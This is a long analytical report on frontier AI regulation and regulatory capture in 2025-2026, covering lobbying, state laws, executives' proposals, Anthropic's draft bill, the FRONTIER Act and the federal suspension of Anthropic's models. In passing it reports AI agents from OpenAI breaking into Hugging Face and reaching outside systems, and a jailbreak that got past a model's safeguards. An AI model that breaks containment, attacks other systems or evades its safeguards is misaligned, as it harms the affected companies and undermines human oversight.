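Companies lobby most when they expect regulation, so high spending may accompany new laws even if it makes them less likely. Suppose that in a quiet year developers spend $1 million and a safety law has a 10% chance of passing. After a serious accident, the chance would rise to 60%, but developers spend $5 million and reduce it to 40%. Laws would then pass four times as often in high-spending years, even though the lobbying had prevented a third of the laws that would otherwise have passed after an accident.

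Spending totals also reveal little about influence on a law's contents. SB 53 passed over the objections of several trade groups, but legislators had already weakened it to satisfy opponents. The California committee's record of those changes is much better evidence of influence than any lobbying total.

There is no comparable record of lobbying or campaign money preventing a federal safety law. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and NDTV Profit notes that contact with even a few lawmakers can help an opponent stop or dilute a bill. But Congress passed no frontier law when OpenAI and Anthropic spent much less on lobbying, and it still had not passed one in 2026, when both companies were asking for federal rules. The difficulty of passing any bill explains the lack of a law in both periods without giving much weight to money.

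The state laws are a better test of Callander's prediction that regulation becomes harder to pass as the industry grows richer. California dropped its audit requirement in 2025, and Illinois adopted one in 2026, when the leading developers were far richer. If wealth alone determined how much regulation the industry could prevent, an audit requirement should have been harder to pass in Illinois than in California.

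## Is developers' support for regulation a sign of capture?

Developers' support for regulation is, by itself, weak evidence of capture. A developer may back a rule because it hurts competitors, because it restrains a race that no company can safely leave on its own, or because its leaders fear the technology. Stronger evidence has to come from a rule's provisions and how they got there. By that standard, the strongest case so far involves industry groups that opposed a law rather than developers that asked for one.

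### Why an industry might want regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. He listed four favours an industry might want from government: subsidies, barriers to new competitors, limits on substitute products, and fixed prices. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) starts from Stigler's article and expects large technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them.

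Companies can win such favours because each has much more at stake than any of its customers. Suppose a rule costs 100 million customers $1 a year each and gives five companies $20 million each. Few customers would spend an afternoon fighting over $1, but each company would hire lobbyists.

The state frontier laws offer developers no subsidies or fixed prices, so the favour to look for is a barrier to competitors. A rule can create one without mentioning competitors if it costs every company the same amount. Suppose two companies each make $2 profit on every $20 subscription they sell, and a new rule costs each of them $5 million a year.

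| | Large company | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| **Subscriptions sold per year** | 50 million | 1 million |
| **Revenue** | $1 billion | $20 million |
| **Profit before the rule** | $100 million | $2 million |
| **Cost of the rule per subscription** | $0.10 | $5 |
| **Result after the rule** | $95 million profit | $3 million loss |

The small company closes. If all its customers move to the large company, the large company's profit rises to $97 million, still $3 million less than without the rule. It gains from the rule only if it can also raise its price by about 6 cents. A company with no other competitor could do that easily, but a company with several large rivals might not. Raising rivals' costs therefore pays only when the rule drives out or weakens enough of the competition.

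A $500 million revenue threshold reverses the effect in this example, because the large company pays $5 million and the small one pays nothing. The difference between companies above the threshold is small. A rival with $600 million in revenue would pay about 17 cents per subscription, 7 cents more than the large company. Those 7 cents are a third of 1% of the price.

Training costs already keep most companies out of the market for frontier models. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) finds that this market tends towards monopoly, because a model is very expensive to train and cheap to supply to each additional customer. If a training run costs $1 billion, a $5 million audit adds 0.5%. A rule is more likely to exclude a competitor by requiring something the competitor's business model makes impossible than by raising its costs. For example, a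 company that gives away its model's weights cannot comply with a duty to withdraw the model later, however rich it is.

Self-interested companies also need a respectable argument for regulation. The economist Bruce Yandle illustrated this in 1983 with American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because legal shops were their competition. Politicians could please both groups while citing only the Baptists' moral reasons. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the story to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists.

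The Baptists in Yandle's story may be right and sincere. The story suggests a way to identify the bootleggers, who want the shops closed but do not want the police to enforce the law against bootlegging. Similarly, a developer seeking an advantage is likely to favour duties it already meets and resist strong enforcement against itself.

### What would prove capture

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss edited the 2013 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture* partly because people made the accusation too easily. Carpenter's chapter on detecting capture sets three requirements:

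1. State what the public interest requires, in a form that others can dispute.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry meant to cause the move, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused at least part of it.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) condenses the definition of regulatory capture into two conditions: the policy outcome goes against the public interest, and industry influence produced it through particular mechanisms. By this definition, successful lobbying for a good law is not capture, and neither is a bad law that legislators wrote without industry influence.

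Capture can also weaken rules. Stigler's followers looked mainly for strict rules that kept newcomers out, but Carpenter uses "corrosive capture" for cases where an industry loosens rules that bind it.

The removal of audits from California's SB 53 comes closest to meeting the standard. Governor Newsom's expert group had called independent risk assessment essential, which provides a view of the public interest from outside the industry. Legislators then dropped the audits, and the Assembly committee attributed the change to opponents' concerns. The case is still incomplete because the committee did not record who asked for the change, and one could reasonably argue that auditors were not ready.

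Anthropic supported SB 53, while its trade group TechNet opposed the bill. This division of labour may be common. Wei and colleagues report that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. A developer's public endorsements therefore show only part of its influence.

The wider pattern that CSIS found, in which modest bills became law and strict ones failed, fits corrosive capture but does not establish it. To meet Carpenter's first two requirements, an analyst would have to show that the strict bills would have served the public better. Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047, one of the strict bills, are an argument that it would not have.

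### What interviews and news articles can show

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions of 40 to 60 minutes. The experts came from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. The researchers showed the experts a table of ways in which an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

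| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Controlling what information governments receive | 9 |
| Status of technical experts and executives | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They worried mainly that companies' influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three raised the possibility that companies would use regulation against competitors, and two of them doubted it. An economist said the idea of regulatory barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs".

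A former congressional staffer described a more modest form of self-interest, in which large companies may want their existing practices written into law so that they avoid new spending and their competitors have to match them. This fairly describes what SB 53 did, but it does not show that the law harmed the public, because the public may need careless companies to match careful ones.

The interviews help show how influence works, since much of it happens in private, but they cannot measure how much it changed policy. How many experts mention agenda-setting depends partly on whom the researchers invited and on the table they showed them. Some answers are out of date. One expert said developers were not yet trying to build legal barriers because they had not succeeded commercially, which is no longer true.

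*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) used news articles instead. Seven experts met weekly for ten months and listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories, including lobbying, officials moving into industry jobs, and disregard for existing laws. The researchers then looked for these mechanisms in 100 articles and found 249 instances.

The researchers drew 25 of the articles at random from 100 that the experts had collected on regulation and capture. They chose the other 75 from more than 24,000 search results for Reuters coverage of three periods around AI summits and the negotiation of the EU's AI Act.

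| | Experts' collection | Reuters |
|---|---|---|
| **Articles** | 25 | 75 |
| **Instances of capture mechanisms per article** | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| **Articles that mention lobbying** | 40% | 3% |
| **Articles that mention officials moving between government and industry** | 24% | 5% |

The differences between the columns show how much the choice of articles affects the result. Reuters is the better guide to ordinary coverage, but journalists can report only the influence they discover, so a mechanism that appears in 3% of articles may be rare or well hidden.

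Classifying the articles was also difficult. Two people independently read each of the 100 articles. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 and had none in common for 35. They settled disagreements by discussion and dropped mechanisms that one of them thought the evidence did not support. This made the classification more careful, but another pair of readers might have produced a different count.

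The larger problem is that the method counts attempts and arguments, not outcomes. The most common argument in the articles was that regulation stifles innovation, which Birhane and colleagues treat as a way to justify capture. But the argument is sometimes true. To meet Carpenter's first requirement, a researcher would have to examine the particular rule to see whether it is true in that case. The list also includes companies that pose as guardians of safety without taking meaningful action, so both opposing regulation and appearing to welcome it can count as capture.

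Birhane and colleagues say they do not measure how far capture occurs or what causes it. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* similarly states that the team could not draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of power. The articles also end in March 2025, before any US state had passed a frontier law.

### Safety research as an argument against law

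Companies can oppose regulation by pointing to their own safety work. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) compares this to backburning, in which firefighters set a controlled fire to stop a larger one. A developer's voluntary tests and policies leave less room for rules written by others.

Their main example is testing models for dangerous capabilities. Developers call the tests rigorous, which supports the claim that companies can govern themselves. But they also call the science "nascent", meaning too young for detailed laws. In its 2024 response to SB 1047, Anthropic wrote that this immaturity "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Governments and companies then pay for more research, which makes the tests more credible while legislation is delayed.

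The two claims are partly compatible, because a test can be good enough for a policy that a company revises every few months and still be a poor basis for a statute that takes years to amend. But this supports giving a regulator the power to update its rules rather than leaving the decision to companies.

Yew and Judge are describing an effect that the safety work can have, whatever its purpose. They do not argue that the work is useless or that companies are insincere about it. Developers' voluntary frameworks became the basis for laws in three states, so they did not prevent legislation, but they may have limited it to what companies were already doing. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* makes a related complaint, that most safety efforts have been voluntary and led by industry.

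Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) warns that powerful companies may use safety laws to enrich themselves unjustly. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, Metcalf considers AI safety especially vulnerable because it is technically complex, the stakes are high and a few companies hold most of the power. Captured rules could shut out smaller developers. Metcalf also finds existing proposals for preventing capture inadequate.

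If both warnings are right, a company's support for or opposition to a safety law doesn't show whether it is acting against the public interest. The two warnings also lead to different remedies. Dickinson would rely mostly on general law, such as liability for harm and contract law, because rules that apply to everyone are harder for one industry to shape in its favor. That approach is weakest for the very large accidents that frontier laws address, since a court cannot collect more than a company owns.

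*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central government regulator, noting that capture need not involve corruption, because officials may come to see problems as the industry does. Groups other than AI companies could also influence such a regulator. AI threatens the incomes of doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies, who might use safety rules to protect themselves.

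Private regulators have the same weakness. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that governments license private companies to regulate AI developers. Hadfield and Clark warned that these companies, which would sell their services to developers, might help the developers cheat on the government's goals. The bill that Anthropic drafted three years later carries the same risk.

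### Three chief executives ask for regulation

By July 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published detailed proposals for regulating frontier models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that all three wanted outside testing before release and a body that could limit access to dangerous models. They disagreed about who should have the final say.

| | Existing body used as a model | Proposal |
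|---|---|---|
| **Dario Amodei, Anthropic** | Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft | A federal agency that can block a release from the start |
| **Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind** | FINRA, the US brokerage industry's own regulator | A body that the industry funds and the government oversees, with voluntary reviews that could become mandatory |
| **Sam Altman, OpenAI** | International Atomic Energy Agency | A US-led international forum that certifies countries and companies, with access to models and markets as the reward |

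The three proposals carry different risks of capture. Hassabis's regulator would depend on the industry for money. Altman's forum could shut a competitor out of a market, so it would matter a great deal who wrote the conditions for joining. A developer would have the most to lose under Amodei's agency, which could stop a finished model immediately.

Critics made a simple argument about all three. The leading developers already have lawyers, security teams and contacts in government, so they could get through a complicated certification process more easily than a start-up or an open-source project. Rules meant to make AI safer would then protect the companies that proposed them.

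Supporters can reply that the rules would exempt small companies. Anthropic's June 2026 framework covers only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The spending test would cover a well-funded newcomer with no revenue yet, while the state laws mostly exempt such companies. Incumbents might fear such a challenger, but it could also build a dangerous model. A company spending $1 billion a year on research could afford an audit, so the larger risk to it would be a slow or biased decision on whether it may release its model.

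Another reply is that much of the industry has paid to fight regulation. Andreessen Horowitz's founders and OpenAI's president funded Leading the Future, and Meta ran its own campaigns. Developers are therefore not acting as a single industry, contrary to the simplest form of Stigler's theory. But this opposition does not rule out capture by the companies that support regulation, because rivals would also oppose a rule that raised their costs.

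Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of capture, because the companies making them would themselves benefit from having no rules. They cite Andreessen Horowitz as one example. Meta later withdrew $25 million of the $65 million it had put into its midterm campaign, as thezvi noted, so opposition from that part of the industry may be weakening.

The proposals may also reflect a wish for predictability rather than capture or conviction. In the weeks when they appeared, the Trump administration intervened twice to restrict or delay frontier models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A company that expects officials to stop its models anyway may prefer a known procedure to an improvised one. That would explain why executives who disagreed about so much made similar proposals at the same time. It explains Altman's proposal less well, because he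 had previewed it in April.

President Trump raised a different objection in September, when the same executives called for slower development. According to WLRN, Trump asked when any industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He also called the idea that AI will take over the world a "hoax".

Trump's question gives reason to doubt his conclusion. If executives never ask for rules that would ruin them, the rules they are asking for probably wouldn't, and Trump has no reason to fear for the industry. But if the rules would ruin them, their request is unusually good evidence that they believe the danger is real.

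Neither extreme is likely. A company can want a costly rule if its rivals must obey it too, as in the two-developer game. Still, a vague request for regulation proves little, as Trump's question suggests. The details of a company's preferred bill are more informative, and one such bill became public in October.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported on 16 October 2026 that an Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the proposals in the framework the company had published earlier that year. The bill would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and undergo independent evaluation.

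The obvious comparison is the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of a discussion draft released in June (Fortune, *Congress needs an AI framework now*, 2026).

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluators** | A Commerce Department official licenses them | They register with the Commerce Department, and developers may pay them if the fee does not depend on the result |
| **Who can stop a model** | The commerce secretary | A federal judge in Washington, DC, at the Commerce Department's request |
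| **Grounds for stopping it** | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control |
| **Power to write further rules** | Very strong | Almost none |
| **State laws** | June draft overrode state rules on model development for three years; November plan keeps stricter state laws | Overrides state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting |

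Anthropic's draft is stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some respects. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* (thezvi) includes comments from Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who pointed out that the draft would keep auditors at work continuously and give them better access to information. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

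But an evaluator whose fee does not depend on the result still has a reason to please the developer. An evaluator that earns $5 million a year from one company could lose all of it if the company hires someone else after a harsh report. Yew and Judge compare this to credit rating agencies, which banks paid to rate the banks' own bonds. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company was still looking for ways to prevent "evaluator shopping".

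What evaluators judge also matters. Under the June draft of the federal bill, they would review whether a developer followed its own framework and whether its protections were adequate, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Judging adequacy is the more demanding task, and Illinois does not require it.

The harshest criticism concerned the power to stop a model. The newsletter thezvi argued that the government should be able to stop a model first and debate it afterwards, because some AI accidents would be irreversible. The draft lets a judge act quickly, even before hearing from the developer, but only if the Commerce Department asks. Much of what the department knows about the model might come from an evaluator the developer chose.

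Cimino replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse, but that the standard for using it must not be so high that nobody does. Anthropic had particular reason to worry about abuse, because the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Bullock, who thought the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, accepted that someone who took safety seriously might limit these powers if they did not trust the president.

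CNA reported that the draft would prohibit any other federal agency from suspending a model. Cimino said it would not replace the government's other national security powers or export controls. A court might have to reconcile those two statements.

Critics also thought the damage threshold was too high, because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did far less damage than it requires. Cimino said Anthropic had taken the figures from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. He also said the draft requires developers to report a model that breaks containment and reaches outside systems, so a similar attack could trigger a report even if it could not justify a shutdown. A judge could also halt a model that a company was using only internally, which thezvi called a big improvement.

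In June, as CNA noted, Anthropic argued that states should keep "full authority to legislate" unless Congress passed a strong law. Critics said Anthropic's October draft bill was not strong enough to meet that condition. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* lists third-party audits among the subjects on which the draft would preempt state law. Illinois had required such audits only three months before.

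OpenAI had already proposed a similar exchange. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the company's June blueprint would override state laws once federal law had incorporated them. The FRONTIER Act's forerunner would also have preempted state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its sweeping preemption made it worse than nothing as written.

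Cimino defended some preemption as necessary to win votes from members of Congress who would not otherwise support a bill. He said the draft left states free to protect children and whistleblowers and preserved developers' liability under state common law. He added that Anthropic would revise the draft to give states a clearer role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a company can shut down its models.

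The draft gets mixed results under Carpenter's three requirements. The public interest is open to dispute here, because a strong blocking power protects people from a reckless developer but also lets a president punish a company he dislikes. Someone concerned only with accidents should prefer the FRONTIER Act's version, but anyone equally worried about abuse of power could prefer to have a judge decide.

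The draft gives regulators almost no power to write further rules, which is harder to defend. Anthropic had argued in 2024 that safety science was too young for prescriptive laws, which is a good reason to let a regulator update the details. Fear of a hostile administration could explain the omission, but so could a wish to avoid new duties. The bootlegger comparison also fits best here, because the draft combines duties that Anthropic largely meets already with weaker enforcement than the rival bill has. Safety advocates, the supposed Baptists, were among those who attacked the draft.

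The third requirement is partly met, because Anthropic wrote a bill and showed it to lawmakers in private. But the second requirement is not yet met, because policy has not changed. Congress has not passed the draft, and there is no evidence that legislators have weakened the FRONTIER Act to match it. Wei and colleagues caution against declaring that companies have captured a policy while it is still being debated.

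Both the FRONTIER Act's November plan and Amodei's essay at the end of that month moved away from the position on preemption in Anthropic's draft. If Congress later substituted Anthropic's court procedure for the commerce secretary's power to suspend a model, the case for capture would depend on who had asked for the change and whether the original power would have served the public better.

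## Did incidents, security fears and voters push Washington to act?

Security fears pushed the federal government to act in 2026, but mainly through steps officials could take without Congress. Alarm about Anthropic's Mythos model led to a voluntary testing scheme, which President Trump signed in June. Ten days later, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models offline. Congress has still not passed a frontier safety law, despite an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company and an election in which many voters cared about AI.

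| Date in 2026 | Event | Federal response |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic gives Mythos only to selected organisations | Officials start drafting an order on testing before release |
| 21 May | Technology executives call Trump to object | Trump postpones the order |
| 2 June | | Trump signs a revised order |
| 4 June | | Two House members publish a draft AI law |
| 12 June | Amazon has reported a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 | Commerce restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 until 30 June |
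| 26 June | OpenAI limits its release of GPT-5.6 | The White House had asked it to |
| 21–23 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents broke into Hugging Face | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act |
| 9–14 September | OpenAI asks for mandatory rules, and leading developers call for a slowdown | Trump rejects the calls, and the House holds no vote |
| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress | |
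| 19 November | | The FRONTIER Act's Democratic author publishes a stricter plan |

### From Mythos to a voluntary order

Before Mythos, the White House opposed even modest frontier rules. Utah's HB 286 used the same two thresholds as California's SB 53 and would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. On 12 February the White House told a Utah Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

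Mythos could find unknown software vulnerabilities and combine them into complete attacks. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic first gave it to 12 American technology and financial companies, then to about 40 more, so they could fix their software before hackers found the same flaws. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the administration's response, largely because he feared attacks on the financial system. By May, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, was suggesting a licensing system like the one for new drugs.

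The order officials drafted was much weaker. Under it, developers could choose to give security agencies access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had all called him to object, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI supported the order. Trump said he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. Sacks feared that voluntary review would turn into licensing, but *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that the draft expressly ruled this out.

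Trump signed an order on 2 June that was nearly identical to the shelved one, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The notable change was a cut in the access period from 90 days to 30. The Washington Times (2026) reported that companies had worried about product delays. If a new model adds 20% to Anthropic's revenue, as assumed earlier, the shorter period would cut the cost of waiting from $3.3 billion to $1.1 billion. Compliance cost was not the obstacle, since Musk's and Zuckerberg's companies could easily have paid the staff to work with government testers.

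Alarm about Mythos explains why a White House that had fought Utah's bill in February was considering an order at all. Anthropic's fast-rising revenue that spring is a weaker explanation, because Google and Meta had been rich throughout Trump's second term without prompting such an order. The alarm cannot explain the postponement, because it was as strong on 21 May as on 2 June. Competition between companies and with China better explains the delay and the shorter access period.

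The signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, makes the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for deciding which models are powerful enough to qualify, using classified tests. Its section on frontier models states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

### The June directive

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards. Amazon's researchers found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that got past some of those safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described it to Bessent on 11 June. At least five other companies called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

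The next day, officials spent hours trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. The Commerce Department then ordered the company to get government approval before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone that evening.

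In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. Trump's disclaimer about licensing did not prevent it, because Commerce relied on separate powers. Charlie Bullock told Herrera and Nolan that the directive was on "very shaky legal ground", since Congress had not designed those powers for AI models that the public uses online.

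Anthropic did not consent to the directive. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair process set out in law. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but if it is correct, the jailbreak had not revealed a new danger, and officials were reacting to what they feared Fable could do.

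**Capacity to pay** had little to do with the decision to act. The directive had no revenue threshold, and no published account mentions officials considering whether Anthropic could afford to comply. Anthropic earned about $90 million a day on average in the first half of the year. If the two models would have added 20% to that, having them offline for 19 days cost the company roughly $340 million. It had recently raised $65 billion and could absorb the loss, but a poor company would have had to obey the same order.

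Money may have helped end the suspension, though, and a small developer might have stayed offline for longer. Within weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also promised the government dedicated staff and computing power for testing.

**Competition** is harder to rule out. Axios did not name the five other companies that called officials, so some may have been rivals that stood to gain. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had good reason not to damage the company. Foreign competition may also have encouraged Commerce to lift the controls, though The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributes this explanation to commentators, not officials.

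Poor relations between Anthropic and the administration probably mattered too. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials had already threatened export controls because they believed Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign company with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had cut off the company without any such threat. The NSA was also pressing for emergency controls before Fable came out. The jailbreak explains why Commerce acted on 12 June, but the same report about a more trusted company might have led only to a phone call.

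Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments. The directive thus left Anthropic with new duties but did not create an industry-wide rule.

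### The delay of GPT-5.6

Sam Altman went to Washington in early June to argue against requiring developers to get government approval for new models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026). Three weeks later, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

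OpenAI agreed, although Altman said publicly that the process was not ideal. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely on 9 July after receiving what it called a green light from the government. A White House official replied that OpenAI had not needed permission, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Both descriptions could be accurate. No law required approval, but OpenAI had just seen the government force a rival's models offline and had good reason to wait.

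The request also suggests that the administration had motives besides hostility to Anthropic. Altman was on good enough terms with Trump to sit beside him at the G7 summit in June, but his company's model faced restrictions too.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican, California) and Lori Trahan (Democrat, Massachusetts) published on 4 June. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) explains that the draft would turn the leading state laws on transparency, audits and whistleblowers into national standards. Large developers would have to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits, or face civil penalties.

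All of this was in the draft almost seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. The printed text of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is timestamped 10:56 the next morning, and Obernolte introduced the bill on 23 July. He called it "a long time in the making", according to the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI*. The attack may have brought the bill more attention, but it was not the source of the main requirements.

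Other bills are more closely connected to the attack. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced on the same day, would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down a model that takes dangerous actions its developer did not intend. The planned Stop Rogue AI Act, which its sponsors announced in September, would set guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents. But Senator Mark Warner had already proposed mandatory NSA testing when OpenAI made its disclosure, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026).

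The FRONTIER Act adjusts its duties to a developer's resources more finely than the state laws do. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, describes three levels:

- Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents.
- Large developers would also need an outside body to certify that they follow their chosen safety framework.
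- For very large developers, a licensed organisation would judge whether their safety practices are good enough.

The capacity explanation predicts this about a rule's contents, but it does not explain why Obernolte and Trahan wrote the bill in 2026, when several developers had been rich for years. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* places their draft just after the Illinois legislature passed its audit bill and Trump signed his order. The Illinois vote may have given them a reason to act as well as a model to copy.

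Preemption caused the most opposition. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the draft's three-year freeze on state laws. The bill introduced in July still barred states from imposing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

Trahan's plan of 19 November would let states keep stricter rules in these areas. For example, if the federal law gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, that deadline would replace California's 15-day one, but a state could still require a report within 24 hours. A state law that required faster reports but weaker audits would be harder to compare with the federal law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would decide which law was more protective.

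Trahan published the plan 16 days after the election. The objections to preemption were already months old, so the result did not cause them, but it probably made compromise with Republicans less necessary. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. The new version would also require audits and disclosure when developers use AI to build new models with little human involvement.

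The bill remains in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and a December vote on a package that included the bill. By late November Trahan had released a summary of her revision but not the full text. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January.

### OpenAI's support for federal audits

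On 9 September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. Its policy chief set out the request in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). The company wanted testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reporting before Congress adjourned in December, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

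OpenAI supported audits before the Hugging Face attack, so the attack was not what persuaded it. Its June policy blueprint, quoted in an article on longform.social, said that large developers should hire an independent auditor every year. The attack more plausibly explains OpenAI's urgency. In August the company asked California to add rules to SB 53, and in September it gave Congress a deadline. Fortune (2026) reported the August request as a break with the assumption that companies always want less regulation.

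OpenAI's September requests did not include a requirement for government approval before release, which Altman had opposed in June. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* argues that well-resourced laboratories already do everything OpenAI requested, which fits the incumbent-interest explanation.

OpenAI also promised to keep supporting state laws until Congress acted. California's governor has since signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which create a framework for independent evaluations and audits of AI systems. The state had removed audits from its frontier law a year earlier, so supporters of audits were still making progress there.

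### Voters and the November election

Many Republican voters wanted stronger rules than Trump's order provided. In a May poll of Republicans by the Future of Life Institute, 79% said the government should test AI models before release, and 87% wanted it to have the power to block models that threaten national security. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and it is easy to support safety testing when a poll does not mention cost or delay. But Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters signed a letter calling for mandatory testing, so the demand did not come only from safety groups.

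In the November election, Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats.

In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, but this doesn't show that they wanted frontier safety rules. The question combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose for their local effects. Suppose 55 out of 100 voters said the subject mattered, of whom 30 were thinking of electricity bills, 15 of jobs and 10 of catastrophic risks. The poll would report the same result if 10 were thinking of bills and 30 of catastrophic risks. Saying that a subject matters also doesn't show which policy a voter wants. Lau and colleagues report that many candidates for state office promised action on data centres and digital surveillance, which the frontier laws don't cover.

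Voters also had many other reasons to choose Democrats, and the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections. The parties did not offer a clear choice on frontier safety, since the FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act each had sponsors from both parties.

A Utah race more directly involved a supporter of frontier rules. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote HB 286, defeated a sitting state senator in a June primary with 69.5% of the vote. Republican primary voters evidently did not punish him for a bill that the White House had condemned. But voters weigh many issues in a local primary, so the result does not show that they supported him because of the bill.

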